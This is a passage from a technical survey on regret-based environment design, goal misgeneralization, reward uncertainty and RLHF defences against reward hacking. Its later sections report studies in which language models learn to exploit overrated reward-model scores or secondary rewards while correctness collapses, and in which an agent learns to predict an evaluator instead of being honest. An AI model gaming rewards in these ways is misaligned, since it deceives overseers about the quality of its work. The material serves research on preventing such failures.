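Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks: the policy that the designer wants (the *protagonist*), a second policy (the *antagonist*) and the adversary.

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
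4. Training pushes the protagonist to lower this number and the other two to raise it.

If quick solutions earn more, the adversary scores highest by choosing the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails. The levels therefore get harder as the protagonist improves. In the original experiments, the protagonist solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a reward-minimizing adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with domain randomization solved neither.

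PAIRED's adversary learns slowly, and it can settle on simple levels that happen to suit the antagonist. *Robust prioritized level replay*, from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, selects from random levels instead of learning to build them. It keeps a buffer of high-regret levels and chooses at random between two steps:

- It runs the policy on new random levels without training on them, estimates the regret, and stores the levels with the highest estimates.
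- It draws levels from the buffer, trains the policy on them, and updates their estimates.

In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), the chance of drawing a stored level depends on its estimated regret and how old that estimate is.

Jiang and colleagues prove that training on new, randomly generated levels can weaken the guarantee on worst-case regret. If values lie between 0 and 1 and a share q of the training uses random levels, the final policy's worst-case regret can exceed the minimum by up to 2q, or 0.2 when q is 10%. In their maze and car-racing experiments, the robust version, which skips this training, did better on unfamiliar levels than the earlier version.

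ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds a third step that makes small random edits to levels from the buffer and keeps the edited levels if their estimated regret is high enough. This can turn one rare level into many similar ones.

### Estimating regret without knowing the best return

Regret depends on the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. PAIRED uses the antagonist's return as a substitute. Jiang and colleagues describe two estimates that need no second policy. *Positive value loss* compares what happened with what the agent's own value network predicted, and averages the amounts by which results beat the predictions. *Maximum Monte Carlo* uses R_max, the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level:

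estimated regret = average over all steps of (R_max − predicted value at that step)

Both estimates can miss a policy that fails consistently. If a mouse always fails in a certain maze and its value network predicts the failure, no outcome is better than predicted, so the positive value loss is zero. Maximum Monte Carlo would still take into account one earlier lucky success. But if the mouse has never found the cheese there, its highest return so far, R_max, is zero and the estimated regret cannot be positive, even though the true regret may be close to 1.

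### What the theorems guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C, where returns lie between 0 and 1.

Their first theorem concerns training for the highest average return. Suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, and training can stop at any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. A policy that pursues only the proxy goal is optimal on 99% of the levels and loses at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most 0.01, which is within the limit. If 95% of the levels after training are distinguishing, with C = 0.8, the same policy can lose more than 0.76 on average. The theorem shows that training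 can stop at such a policy, but not how likely it is to find one.

The second theorem concerns a policy whose largest regret is within 0.02 of the lowest achievable. If the policy can see which level it is in, it can in principle act optimally in all of them, so the lowest achievable value is zero. The policy's regret is then at most 0.02 on every level, and so is its average loss under any distribution over those levels. A policy that pursues a proxy goal and loses 0.8 on even one level exceeds this bound. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within 0.03 of the highest, the bound rises to 0.05.

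The two thresholds of 0.02 are not equally strict. An average loss of 0.02 over all the training levels puts no useful limit on the loss in the distinguishing levels, which make up 1% of the total. To guarantee an average loss of at most 0.02 on those levels, ordinary training would have to come within 0.0002 of the best average over all levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse of the second theorem, that a policy within 0.02 of optimal under every distribution of levels must have a worst-case regret within 0.02 of the minimum. The guarantee is therefore nearly a restatement of the training target, and its practical value depends on whether training can reach that target.

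### When the policy cannot see the level

The bound of 0.02 may no longer hold if part of the level is hidden, like the condition of the robot's bridge, because the smallest worst-case regret can then be above zero. A third theorem covers this situation by adding a term to the bound:

smallest achievable worst-case regret − smallest achievable average regret after training

At the river, the first quantity is 1/6. If every bridge the robot meets after training is sound, the second is zero, and the theorem guarantees only that the robot's value is within 0.02 + 1/6, or about 0.19, of the best. Most of this allowance is necessary, because even the exact minimax-regret policy inspects five times in six and otherwise crosses, so it earns 5/6 at a sound bridge instead of 1. If two thirds of the bridges are sound, the added term is zero and the bound is 0.02.

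### Experiments in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three tasks, each in a 13 × 13 maze with random walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the policies on distinguishing levels.

| Task | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
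| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

In the non-distinguishing levels of the first two tasks, the cheese is in the corner or on the dish. In the distinguishing levels, it is usually elsewhere. In Keys and Chests, each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so an agent that overvalues keys still does well. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so the same agent wastes time on keys it can't use.

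The policies trained by domain randomization remained capable below these thresholds. In the first two tasks, they did well when the cheese was in its usual place, but went to the corner or the dish on distinguishing levels. An earlier study by Langosco and colleagues found that a share of 2% was enough in the video game CoinRun, so the threshold varies from task to task.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with robust replay and ACCEL, using two estimates of regret. One subtracts the policy's latest average return from the highest return it has achieved on the level. The other replaces that highest return with the exact best return possible, which a search algorithm can calculate in these small mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three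 tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

ACCEL needed to draw very few distinguishing levels. In 200 million training steps, domain randomization and ACCEL each draw about 1.6 million new levels, so if 0.001% of these are distinguishing, each method draws about 16. Domain randomization trains on each of them once and discards it, whereas ACCEL can keep them in its buffer and make edited copies.

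Longer training did not always close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing at a share of 0.1% when it trained for more than 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not make it as robust as most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. However, those methods used extra simulation to find levels, and their runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps.

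In Keys and Chests, however, ACCEL with the estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely achieved a high return there by chance. The highest recorded return was therefore too low, and so was the estimated regret. Robust replay with the same estimate was less affected, so ACCEL's edits seem to have made the problem worse by filling the buffer with levels that the estimate ranked too high.

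Adversaries that minimized reward did not solve the problem either. In most Cheese in the Corner runs, about 80% of the levels in the adversaries' buffers were unsolvable because the cheese was unreachable, compared with about 18% of the non-distinguishing levels from the generator. The resulting policies did badly even on non-distinguishing levels.

Whether ACCEL prevents misgeneralization also depends on how its adversary can edit levels. In the main experiments, it could copy distinguishing levels but not create them from other levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let it move the cheese freely or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even though the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. The designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal in advance, but the edits must be able to create levels that distinguish it from the true goal.

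Some of the problem came from how the tasks were built. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input gives the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which makes the dish easier to learn. When the input gave each position once, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even at small shares. Extra copies of the dish's position made agents trained with domain randomization much more likely to learn the wrong goal, but had little effect on those trained with the regret-based methods. Some policies trained with the regret-based methods still did poorly when the cheese was in particular positions.

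### Regret that no policy can remove

If levels are partly hidden from the agent, the adversary can keep choosing levels whose regret no policy can remove. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal at opposite ends. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn −1, so the best policy guesses at random and has an expected regret of 1. The example also includes ordinary mazes, where regret is at most 0.9. A regret-maximizing adversary therefore ends up choosing only the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

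The same can happen at the river. Suppose some rivers have a sign that truthfully reports the condition of the bridge. A robot that reads the sign can have zero regret there. A robot that ignores it and still inspects five times in six has a regret of 1/6, the same as at a river without a sign. Its worst-case regret is already as low as possible, so training for minimax regret gives it no incentive to learn to read the sign.

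Beukman and colleagues also tested a game with 64 levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give −1. On some levels the agent can see which lever is right. On the rest it can't, and all rewards are ten times as large. Guessing on a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while a wrong choice on a visible level has a regret of 2. Robust replay with exact regret trained almost entirely on hidden levels and failed on the visible ones, although its policy had the lowest possible worst-case regret.

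The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, solves a series of games. After the first game, it fixes the policy's behaviour in every history that could arise on the levels the adversary chose. It then removes those levels, minimizes the largest regret on the rest without changing the fixed behaviour, and repeats the process. This keeps the original guarantee and never raises the largest regret on the remaining levels. In the lever game, ReMiDi did as well as robust replay at guessing on the hidden levels and chose correctly on all the visible ones.

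Using ReMiDi requires knowing which histories are possible on which levels, which may be impractical outside small simulators. Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to show the problem ReMiDi addresses, and they note that it had caused little trouble in earlier benchmarks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement of this kind to deal with the extra term in their third theorem.

The adversary can also distort how often hidden facts occur. If 90% of real bridges are sound but only two thirds of the bridges in training are, because of the adversary's choices, the policy learns the wrong odds. According to Beukman and colleagues, *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* corrects for this by training on imagined transitions based on the true distribution of the hidden facts. The designer therefore needs to know that distribution or have a good estimate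 of it.

### Whether the estimates measure regret

The failure in Keys and Chests fits a broader finding by Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*. They compared the usual regret estimates with the agent's success rate on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task. The levels were evenly spread from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, although true regret should fall. Positive value loss was so noisy that it often gave high scores to levels the agent had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's value predictions are poor because it sees only a small part of its surroundings.

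Training with nearly exact regret instead of estimates worked about as well as the paper's best method. This supports the theory, but the test allowed only solvable levels, which is a demanding condition to meet in practice. On unrestricted levels, the same score, one minus the success rate, performed poorly because it favoured levels that no policy could solve.

Rutherford and colleagues propose selecting levels by *learnability* instead. If p is the agent's success rate on a level, its learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. Their method outperformed the usual regret-based methods in four domains, including when each method was tested on the levels where it did worst.

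However, learnability may be a poor way to find levels that reveal the wrong goal. If the corner-seeking mouse reaches the cheese by accident in 2% of its attempts at a distinguishing level, that level's learnability is about 0.02. A difficult maze with the cheese in the corner, which the mouse solves half the time, scores 0.25. Exact regret would rank the distinguishing level higher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization.

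Researchers still took different approaches in 2026. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability and notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses positive value loss, while *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) looks for a better estimate of regret.

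### Whether training reaches the minimum

Even when regret is measured exactly, the theorems apply only if training comes close to the lowest worst-case regret. The guarantees for PAIRED, robust replay and ACCEL all assume that the policy and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can improve by changing its strategy alone. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PAIRED is unlikely to reach one because both sides are neural networks and the resulting optimization problem is known to be unstable.

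They replace the adversary's network with a list of probabilities, one for each level in a fixed set, and add a bonus for spreading the probabilities out. The adversary also learns much faster than the policy. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that training finds a policy whose performance against the adversary's best reply can no longer be improved much by small changes.

This is the first convergence guarantee in the field, but it is weaker than Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem requires, because a policy that no small change improves may still be far from the lowest worst-case regret. The bonus also changes the objective. For a given policy, the adversary's best response gives each level a weight proportional to e^(regret/τ), where τ is the strength of the bonus. Suppose 1% of the levels have a regret of 0.9 and the rest have none. With τ = 0.1, the adversary puts about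 99% of its weight on that 1%, but with τ = 1 it puts only about 2% there.

Monette and colleagues' practical algorithm doesn't meet all of the proof's assumptions. For instance, it replaces levels during training in most tasks. In a maze task where they could calculate regret exactly, the version that used exact regret was much more robust on the hardest solvable levels than any other method they tested. In a harder task without exact regret, using learnability as the score worked better, although the proof does not cover that score.

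### Rare levels need correct rewards

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, but these are unusual cases where designers are least likely to have checked it. Reward errors there matter more when a regret-maximizing adversary chooses the levels. If a mistake in the reward affects one level in 10,000, domain randomization rarely trains on that level, but the adversary may choose it repeatedly until the policy has learned to earn the mistaken reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the problem of uncertain rewards in rare levels to future work.

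Human or automated evaluation can produce the same problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training ambiguous between two goals may cause goal misgeneralization. In its main application, an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict the evaluator's judgment instead of to be honest, even if every judgment during training is correct. Having an adversary search more would not help, because the two goals differ only on levels where the evaluator is wrong, and there an honest answer gets the lower reward.

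The simulator must also be able to produce a level where the intended goal and the wrong goal lead to different behavior. No simulated level can expose an agent that has learned to behave well only in simulation.

### Language models and other recent tests

Later work has studied a wider range of training methods. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents with more than 100 different sequences of training stages and tests each agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to find out whether a designer can predict an agent's behavior in a new environment from how it was trained. Studying sequences matters because modern AI systems usually go through several stages of training, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained each policy in only one.

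*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) presents a way to produce such failures in language models. It starts from the idea that a model may behave like a mixture of policies, and that reinforcement learning may change which of them the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. If two of these policies earn the same reward on every training task, the reward does not favor either one. Regret-based selection could help only if it found tasks where the two policies earn different rewards.

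*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) applies a version of regret-based selection to language models, treating prompts much as ACCEL treats levels. It scores each prompt using the rewards for several of the model's responses, samples the most informative prompts, and rewrites them into new ones. But if those rewards favor the proxy goal, a prompt may show no regret even when the model pursues that goal.

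To test whether training against worst-case regret prevents goal misgeneralization, a researcher could train copies of one model on a set of tasks where only a small, known share of the tasks distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. One copy would train on tasks sampled at random, and another on tasks selected for high regret. Programming tasks with a known working solution would suit this comparison because the best achievable success rate is one, so regret is one minus the model's success rate.

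## What if the reward is the uncertain part?

Training against worst-case regret can keep an agent from learning a proxy goal, but only if the reward is correct. A designer may also be unsure which reward to write down. The mixture framework covers this case if the designer treats each candidate reward function as a separate environment with the same dynamics.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut across a meadow or stay on the road. Its owner probably doesn't mind trampled flowers, in which case the shortcut is worth 1. But the designer gives a weight of 0.05 to a second candidate reward, under which the damage makes the shortcut worth −10. The road is worth 0.6 under both.

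### Averaging over rewards

Assume that nothing the robot observes depends on which candidate is right. In particular, it never sees its reward. Let P(h | π) be the probability of a complete history h under policy π, and Rᵢ(h) the return that candidate i assigns to that history. Because the dynamics are the same, P(h | π) is the same for every candidate. Reordering the sums gives

Σ wᵢ V(π, Rᵢ) = Σ wᵢ Σ P(h | π) Rᵢ(h) = Σ P(h | π) R̄(h) = V(π, R̄)

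where wᵢ is the weight of candidate i and R̄ = Σ wᵢ Rᵢ is the mean reward. This holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest average over the candidates is simply the best policy for the mean reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts this result from a 2007 paper by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same result to find the policy with the lowest average regret.

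The robot's mean reward is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 for the shortcut and 0.6 for the road, so it takes the road. A robot that was certain the shortcut was worth 0.45 would do the same, so the choice doesn't show caution about uncertainty. It depends on the size of the possible loss. If the second candidate gave the shortcut a reward of −6 instead of −10, the mean would be 0.65, and the robot would trample the flowers even though it was just as unsure about them.

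Uncertainty about dynamics is different because the robot can find out whether a bridge is sound or broken and act on that, whereas it has no way to learn about an unobservable reward.

### The weights depend on the units

A reward function has no natural unit. If the designer divides all the second candidate's rewards by ten, that candidate still ranks every policy in the same order, but the averages change.

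| Action | First candidate | Second candidate | Average | Average after dividing the second by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | −10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Road | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.573 |

The robot now takes the shortcut, although neither the weights nor either candidate's preferences have changed. The division has the same effect as cutting the second candidate's weight from 5% to about 0.5%. Dividing by 1.4 would have been enough to change the robot's choice. Saying "I am 95% sure of the first reward" therefore doesn't determine what the robot should do until someone specifies how the two rewards' scales compare.

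This problem doesn't arise when only the dynamics are uncertain, because one reward function measures the results in every environment. When the reward is uncertain, a designer might rescale each candidate reward function so that its best policy is worth 1 and its worst 0. Before rescaling, trampling the flowers was 26 times as bad under the second candidate as taking the road was under the first. Rescaling makes them equally bad, so the robot would take the shortcut whenever the first candidate had more than half the weight.

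Averaging the scores of several automated judges raises the same difficulty. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, first subtract an offset from each judge's scores and divide by a scale factor. They warn that converting scores to ranks doesn't justify adding them, and that scores without a meaningful unit must be calibrated against a common target.

Similar trouble can occur even when the designer wants every reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies language models trained on several rewards at once, such as one for correct answers and one for short answers. If these two are added with equal weight, a short wrong answer scores as much as a long correct one. In the experiments, the models learned to earn the secondary reward almost every time, so the total kept rising while correctness collapsed.

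### What an answer is worth

The equivalence with the mean reward ends as soon as the robot can get evidence about the reward. Suppose it can ask its owner which candidate is right. If the answer is always correct, the robot takes the shortcut when the owner doesn't mind and the road otherwise, for an average of

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98

The agent gets 0.6 without asking, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the reward by less than 0.38. This threshold equals the average regret of taking the road, since the regret is 0.4 with probability 0.95 and zero otherwise. If the owner's answer is wrong one time in ten under either candidate, the threshold falls to about 0.29.

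A robot that plans with a fixed mean reward would never ask, because no answer could change that reward. To calculate the value of asking, the designer has to keep the candidate rewards separate and include the owner's possible answers in the robot's observations. That value also depends on the units, and after the division by ten, a perfect answer is worth only 0.053. The earlier work on asking for help where mistakes are irreversible avoids comparing units because it measures the agent against a mentor.

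### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed inferring the weights on the candidate rewards from the reward that the designer wrote. They treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and assume that the designer chose it because it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. It may be weak evidence about the intended reward for anything that environment didn't contain.

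In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps spent on grass. Let θ be a candidate's list of feature weights and φ̃ the average feature totals of a robot that follows the written reward in the training environment. The intended value of that behaviour is then θ·φ̃, the sum of each weight times its feature total. The probability of θ given the written reward is proportional to

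P(θ) × exp(β θ·φ̃) ÷ Z(θ)

where P(θ) is the prior and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(θ) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written instead. Without it, a candidate that gave high reward to all behaviour would look likely whatever the designer wrote. Calculating Z exactly means solving a planning problem for each of those alternatives, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

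Suppose the training environment contains grass and dirt but no lava. The robot would have spent zero steps on lava during training, whatever reward the designer wrote. The weight on lava is multiplied by zero in both the exponential and Z, so the written reward gives no evidence about it. If the designer wrote a lava weight of zero, the robot shouldn't conclude that lava is harmless.

This inference alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If lava's weight is equally likely to be +10 or −10, the mean is zero, and a robot that maximizes average reward drives through the lava whenever that is the shortest route. Because averaging would discard the inferred uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added risk-averse planning. The robot draws a set of candidate rewards from the posterior, scores each route by its lowest reward under any of them, and chooses the route with the highest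 score.

One version of the planner uses a single worst candidate reward for the whole route, and the other lets the worst candidate change at every step. The second is more pessimistic, much like a rectangular uncertainty set in a robust MDP. It was much more reliable in tests, because a small sample is more likely to contain a bad weight for each kind of terrain, spread across different candidates, than one candidate with bad weights for all of them.

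The worst-case rule's choice also depends on where we set the zero of each candidate reward, just as the maximin robot's choice at the bridge depended on the insurance payment. In the meadow example, the rule selects the road. If we instead measure each candidate's rewards relative to the shortcut, the shortcut is worth 0 under both and the road is worth −0.4 or 10.6, so the rule selects the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to choose a reference point. Giving the starting position a reward of zero makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. In their tests, giving the average features from training a reward of zero worked best, which makes the robot fall back on familiar behaviour.

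The main experiments used grid maps with dirt, grass and a target. Lava covered 5% of each test map but never appeared in training. In the harder versions, the robots received only a list of 50 numbers for each cell, with no indicator for lava. When the written reward was a linear function of these numbers, the risk-averse robot largely avoided lava, while a robot that simply maximized the written reward drove into it. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but only one of them registered lava as the target. The risk-averse robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

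A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to using the posterior well. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on their method, says the risk-averse policy aims for low variance in reward, which also counts a possible windfall against an action. The prior must also include something close to the intended reward. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would express what the designer wanted.

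### Minimax regret and well-chosen questions

Worst-case planning passes up the gold because it doesn't count missed opportunities, whereas regret does. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to a set of possible rewards without putting a prior on them. The designer gives an upper and a lower bound on the reward r(s, a) for each action a in each state s. If f(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times a policy takes that action there, the policy's value is r·f, the sum of each reward times its frequency. The policy's largest regret is

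max over r and g of (r·g − r·f)

where r is any reward within the bounds and g stands for any rival policy.

In the meadow example, the largest regret is 10.6 for the shortcut and 0.4 for the road. These figures depend on each candidate's units but not on its zero point. If the designer divides the second candidate's rewards by 100, the shortcut's largest regret falls to 0.106, so the rule selects the shortcut.

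The step-by-step method for robust MDPs doesn't work here, because it would let the opponent pick a new reward function at each step. Regan and Boutilier instead build up a list of difficult rewards:

1. Find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over the rewards on the list.
2. Find the reward within the bounds under which that policy has the most regret.
3. Add this reward to the list and repeat until step 2 finds no regret higher than the figure from step 1.

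Solving step 2 exactly is practical only for small problems, but a faster approximation usually came within 10% of the exact minimax regret.

The policy and the opponent's reward also help identify which questions are worth asking the user. Each question is whether r(s, a) is at least b, the midpoint of the current bounds on that reward, so either answer halves the gap between them. To choose which action to ask about, the method multiplies each action's gap by how often the current policy or the opponent's rival policy takes that action, and picks the action with the largest result. A user who can't put a number on a reward can answer by choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble, which puts all the rewards on one scale.

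In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this method needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy. The total width of the bounds was then still 67.8% of its starting value. Always asking about the widest gap cut the width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, the regret-based method brought regret almost to zero with questions about only 12% of the 900 rewards. A designer therefore needs to pin down only the parts of the reward function that could change the choice of policy.

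### Doubtful reward models in language-model training

Developers of language models rarely write a reward by hand. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a *reward model* learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This training may eventually lead to one form of *reward hacking*, in which the language model produces responses that the reward model overrates, so the score rises while quality falls.

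A common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. In 2024, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine them: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Only the mean treats the models as candidates to average over, so by the earlier equivalence it adds no caution.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. An imaginary opponent may shift probability towards the lower scores, but pays κ times the relative entropy between the shifted distribution and the original. The resulting score is

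−κ ln(average of e^(−r/κ))

where the average is over the reward models' scores r. If κ is very large, the opponent can't afford to change anything and the result is the mean. As κ approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2κ.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16.

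| κ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance ÷ 2κ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives a lower score than any of the ten models does. The penalty also depends on units, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members, the typical error is about 71%, according to Hahami and colleagues.

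*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared a three-member ensemble that uses the variance penalty with training on a single reward model. A separate model stood in for the true human preference and judged how often the trained model's responses beat human-written ones. The paper's own method, SignCert-PO, needs only one reward model. Training makes responses that score above the average for their prompt more likely and the rest less likely. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move a response across that average, and reduces the influence of responses that a small change would move.

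| Task and model | Before training | One reward model | Penalized ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
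| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On the instruction task, ordinary training made both models worse, while the ensemble roughly prevented the damage but didn't improve on the starting point. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model every time. Its members were smaller than the single model, to keep the total size comparable, but larger members didn't help Pythia 1B. Several of the ensemble results come from a single training run. When Ono and colleagues made the penalty for moving away from the starting model very small, quality collapsed with or without their method, SignCert-PO.

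Other work tries to improve the uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles with Bayesian methods and finds that the reward model's size and starting point matter most. It suggests most earlier studies would have had better results if they had started from a model already tuned to judge responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates the estimates and gives unreliable rewards less influence on training, which reduced reward hacking on three datasets.

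### Planning for the worst preferences

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. The comparisons may still come from people whose preferences differ from those of later users. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore minimize the loss under the worst distribution of comparisons within a fixed distance of the training data:

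min over policies of max over nearby distributions of the average loss

If relative entropy measures the distance, the worst distribution weights comparisons in proportion to e^(loss/τ), much as Monette and colleagues' adversary weights levels by their regret. Training therefore concentrates on the comparisons the model currently gets most wrong. With τ = 0.01, a comparison whose loss is 0.02 higher than another's gets about seven times the weight.

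For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, this raised the score on an instruction-following test from 0.62 to 0.75, and on a mathematics test from 0.03 to 0.22. The score on a multi-step reasoning test fell from 0.44 to 0.36. The gains were much smaller for a model with 1 billion parameters. These tests measure general ability rather than performance under a known change in preferences. In a more direct test, Xu and colleagues trained small models on preferences for text that expressed mostly fear, then shifted the test preferences towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training preferences and got worse as the two diverged, while the robust versions stayed stable.

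*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes both the reward model and the later training robust in this way, and reports better results on unfamiliar datasets for models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. But *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) argues that existing robust methods are often too conservative or require too much computation. Another drawback of giving extra weight to high-loss comparisons is that some have a high loss only because a person picked the wrong response.

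*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) uses a separate, calibrated set of plausible preferences for each comparison. It takes the worst case within each set, then averages over the comparisons. The worst-case preferences can therefore differ from one comparison to the next, even if no single person could hold them all. This is the same kind of pessimism as letting the worst-case reward change at every step of a robot's route.

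### When the reward models make the same mistakes

All the ensemble rules assume that the members make different mistakes. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the mean error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The first term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the second approaches ρσ². So an ensemble of any size can do no better than 1/ρ independent models.

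*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli's simulation of independent judges reached about 94%. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, even with access to the correct answers.

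Training makes shared errors more harmful because it searches for high-scoring responses, including those that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab analyse the simplest kind of search, which generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If the error in the mean score has variance v and its extremes are no more common than in a normal distribution, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant offset. With 1,000 responses and a standard deviation of 1 for each judge's error, this limit is 3.7 for one judge and 1.2 for nine independent judges. For nine judges with the correlation that Kohli found, it is 2.5.

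Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the ensemble members share. Suppose every reward model gives a long, confident answer a score of 0.9. The answer may really be that good, or its true quality may be 0.5 and every model may overrate it by 0.4. In both cases the variance penalty is zero and the minimum score is 0.9. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that an ensemble's scores can't separate quality from shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions. The same problem arises when world models all wrongly predict that a bridge is sound.

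Afrin and Shihab also compared ways to combine five judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and each method picked one answer per problem. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, the minimum and the variance penalty each for 10.8%, and a single judge chosen in advance for 7.5%. None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear, partly because only 3% of the answers were correct. But using five judges did beat using one by 2.8 percentage points when averaged over all possible choices of judge.

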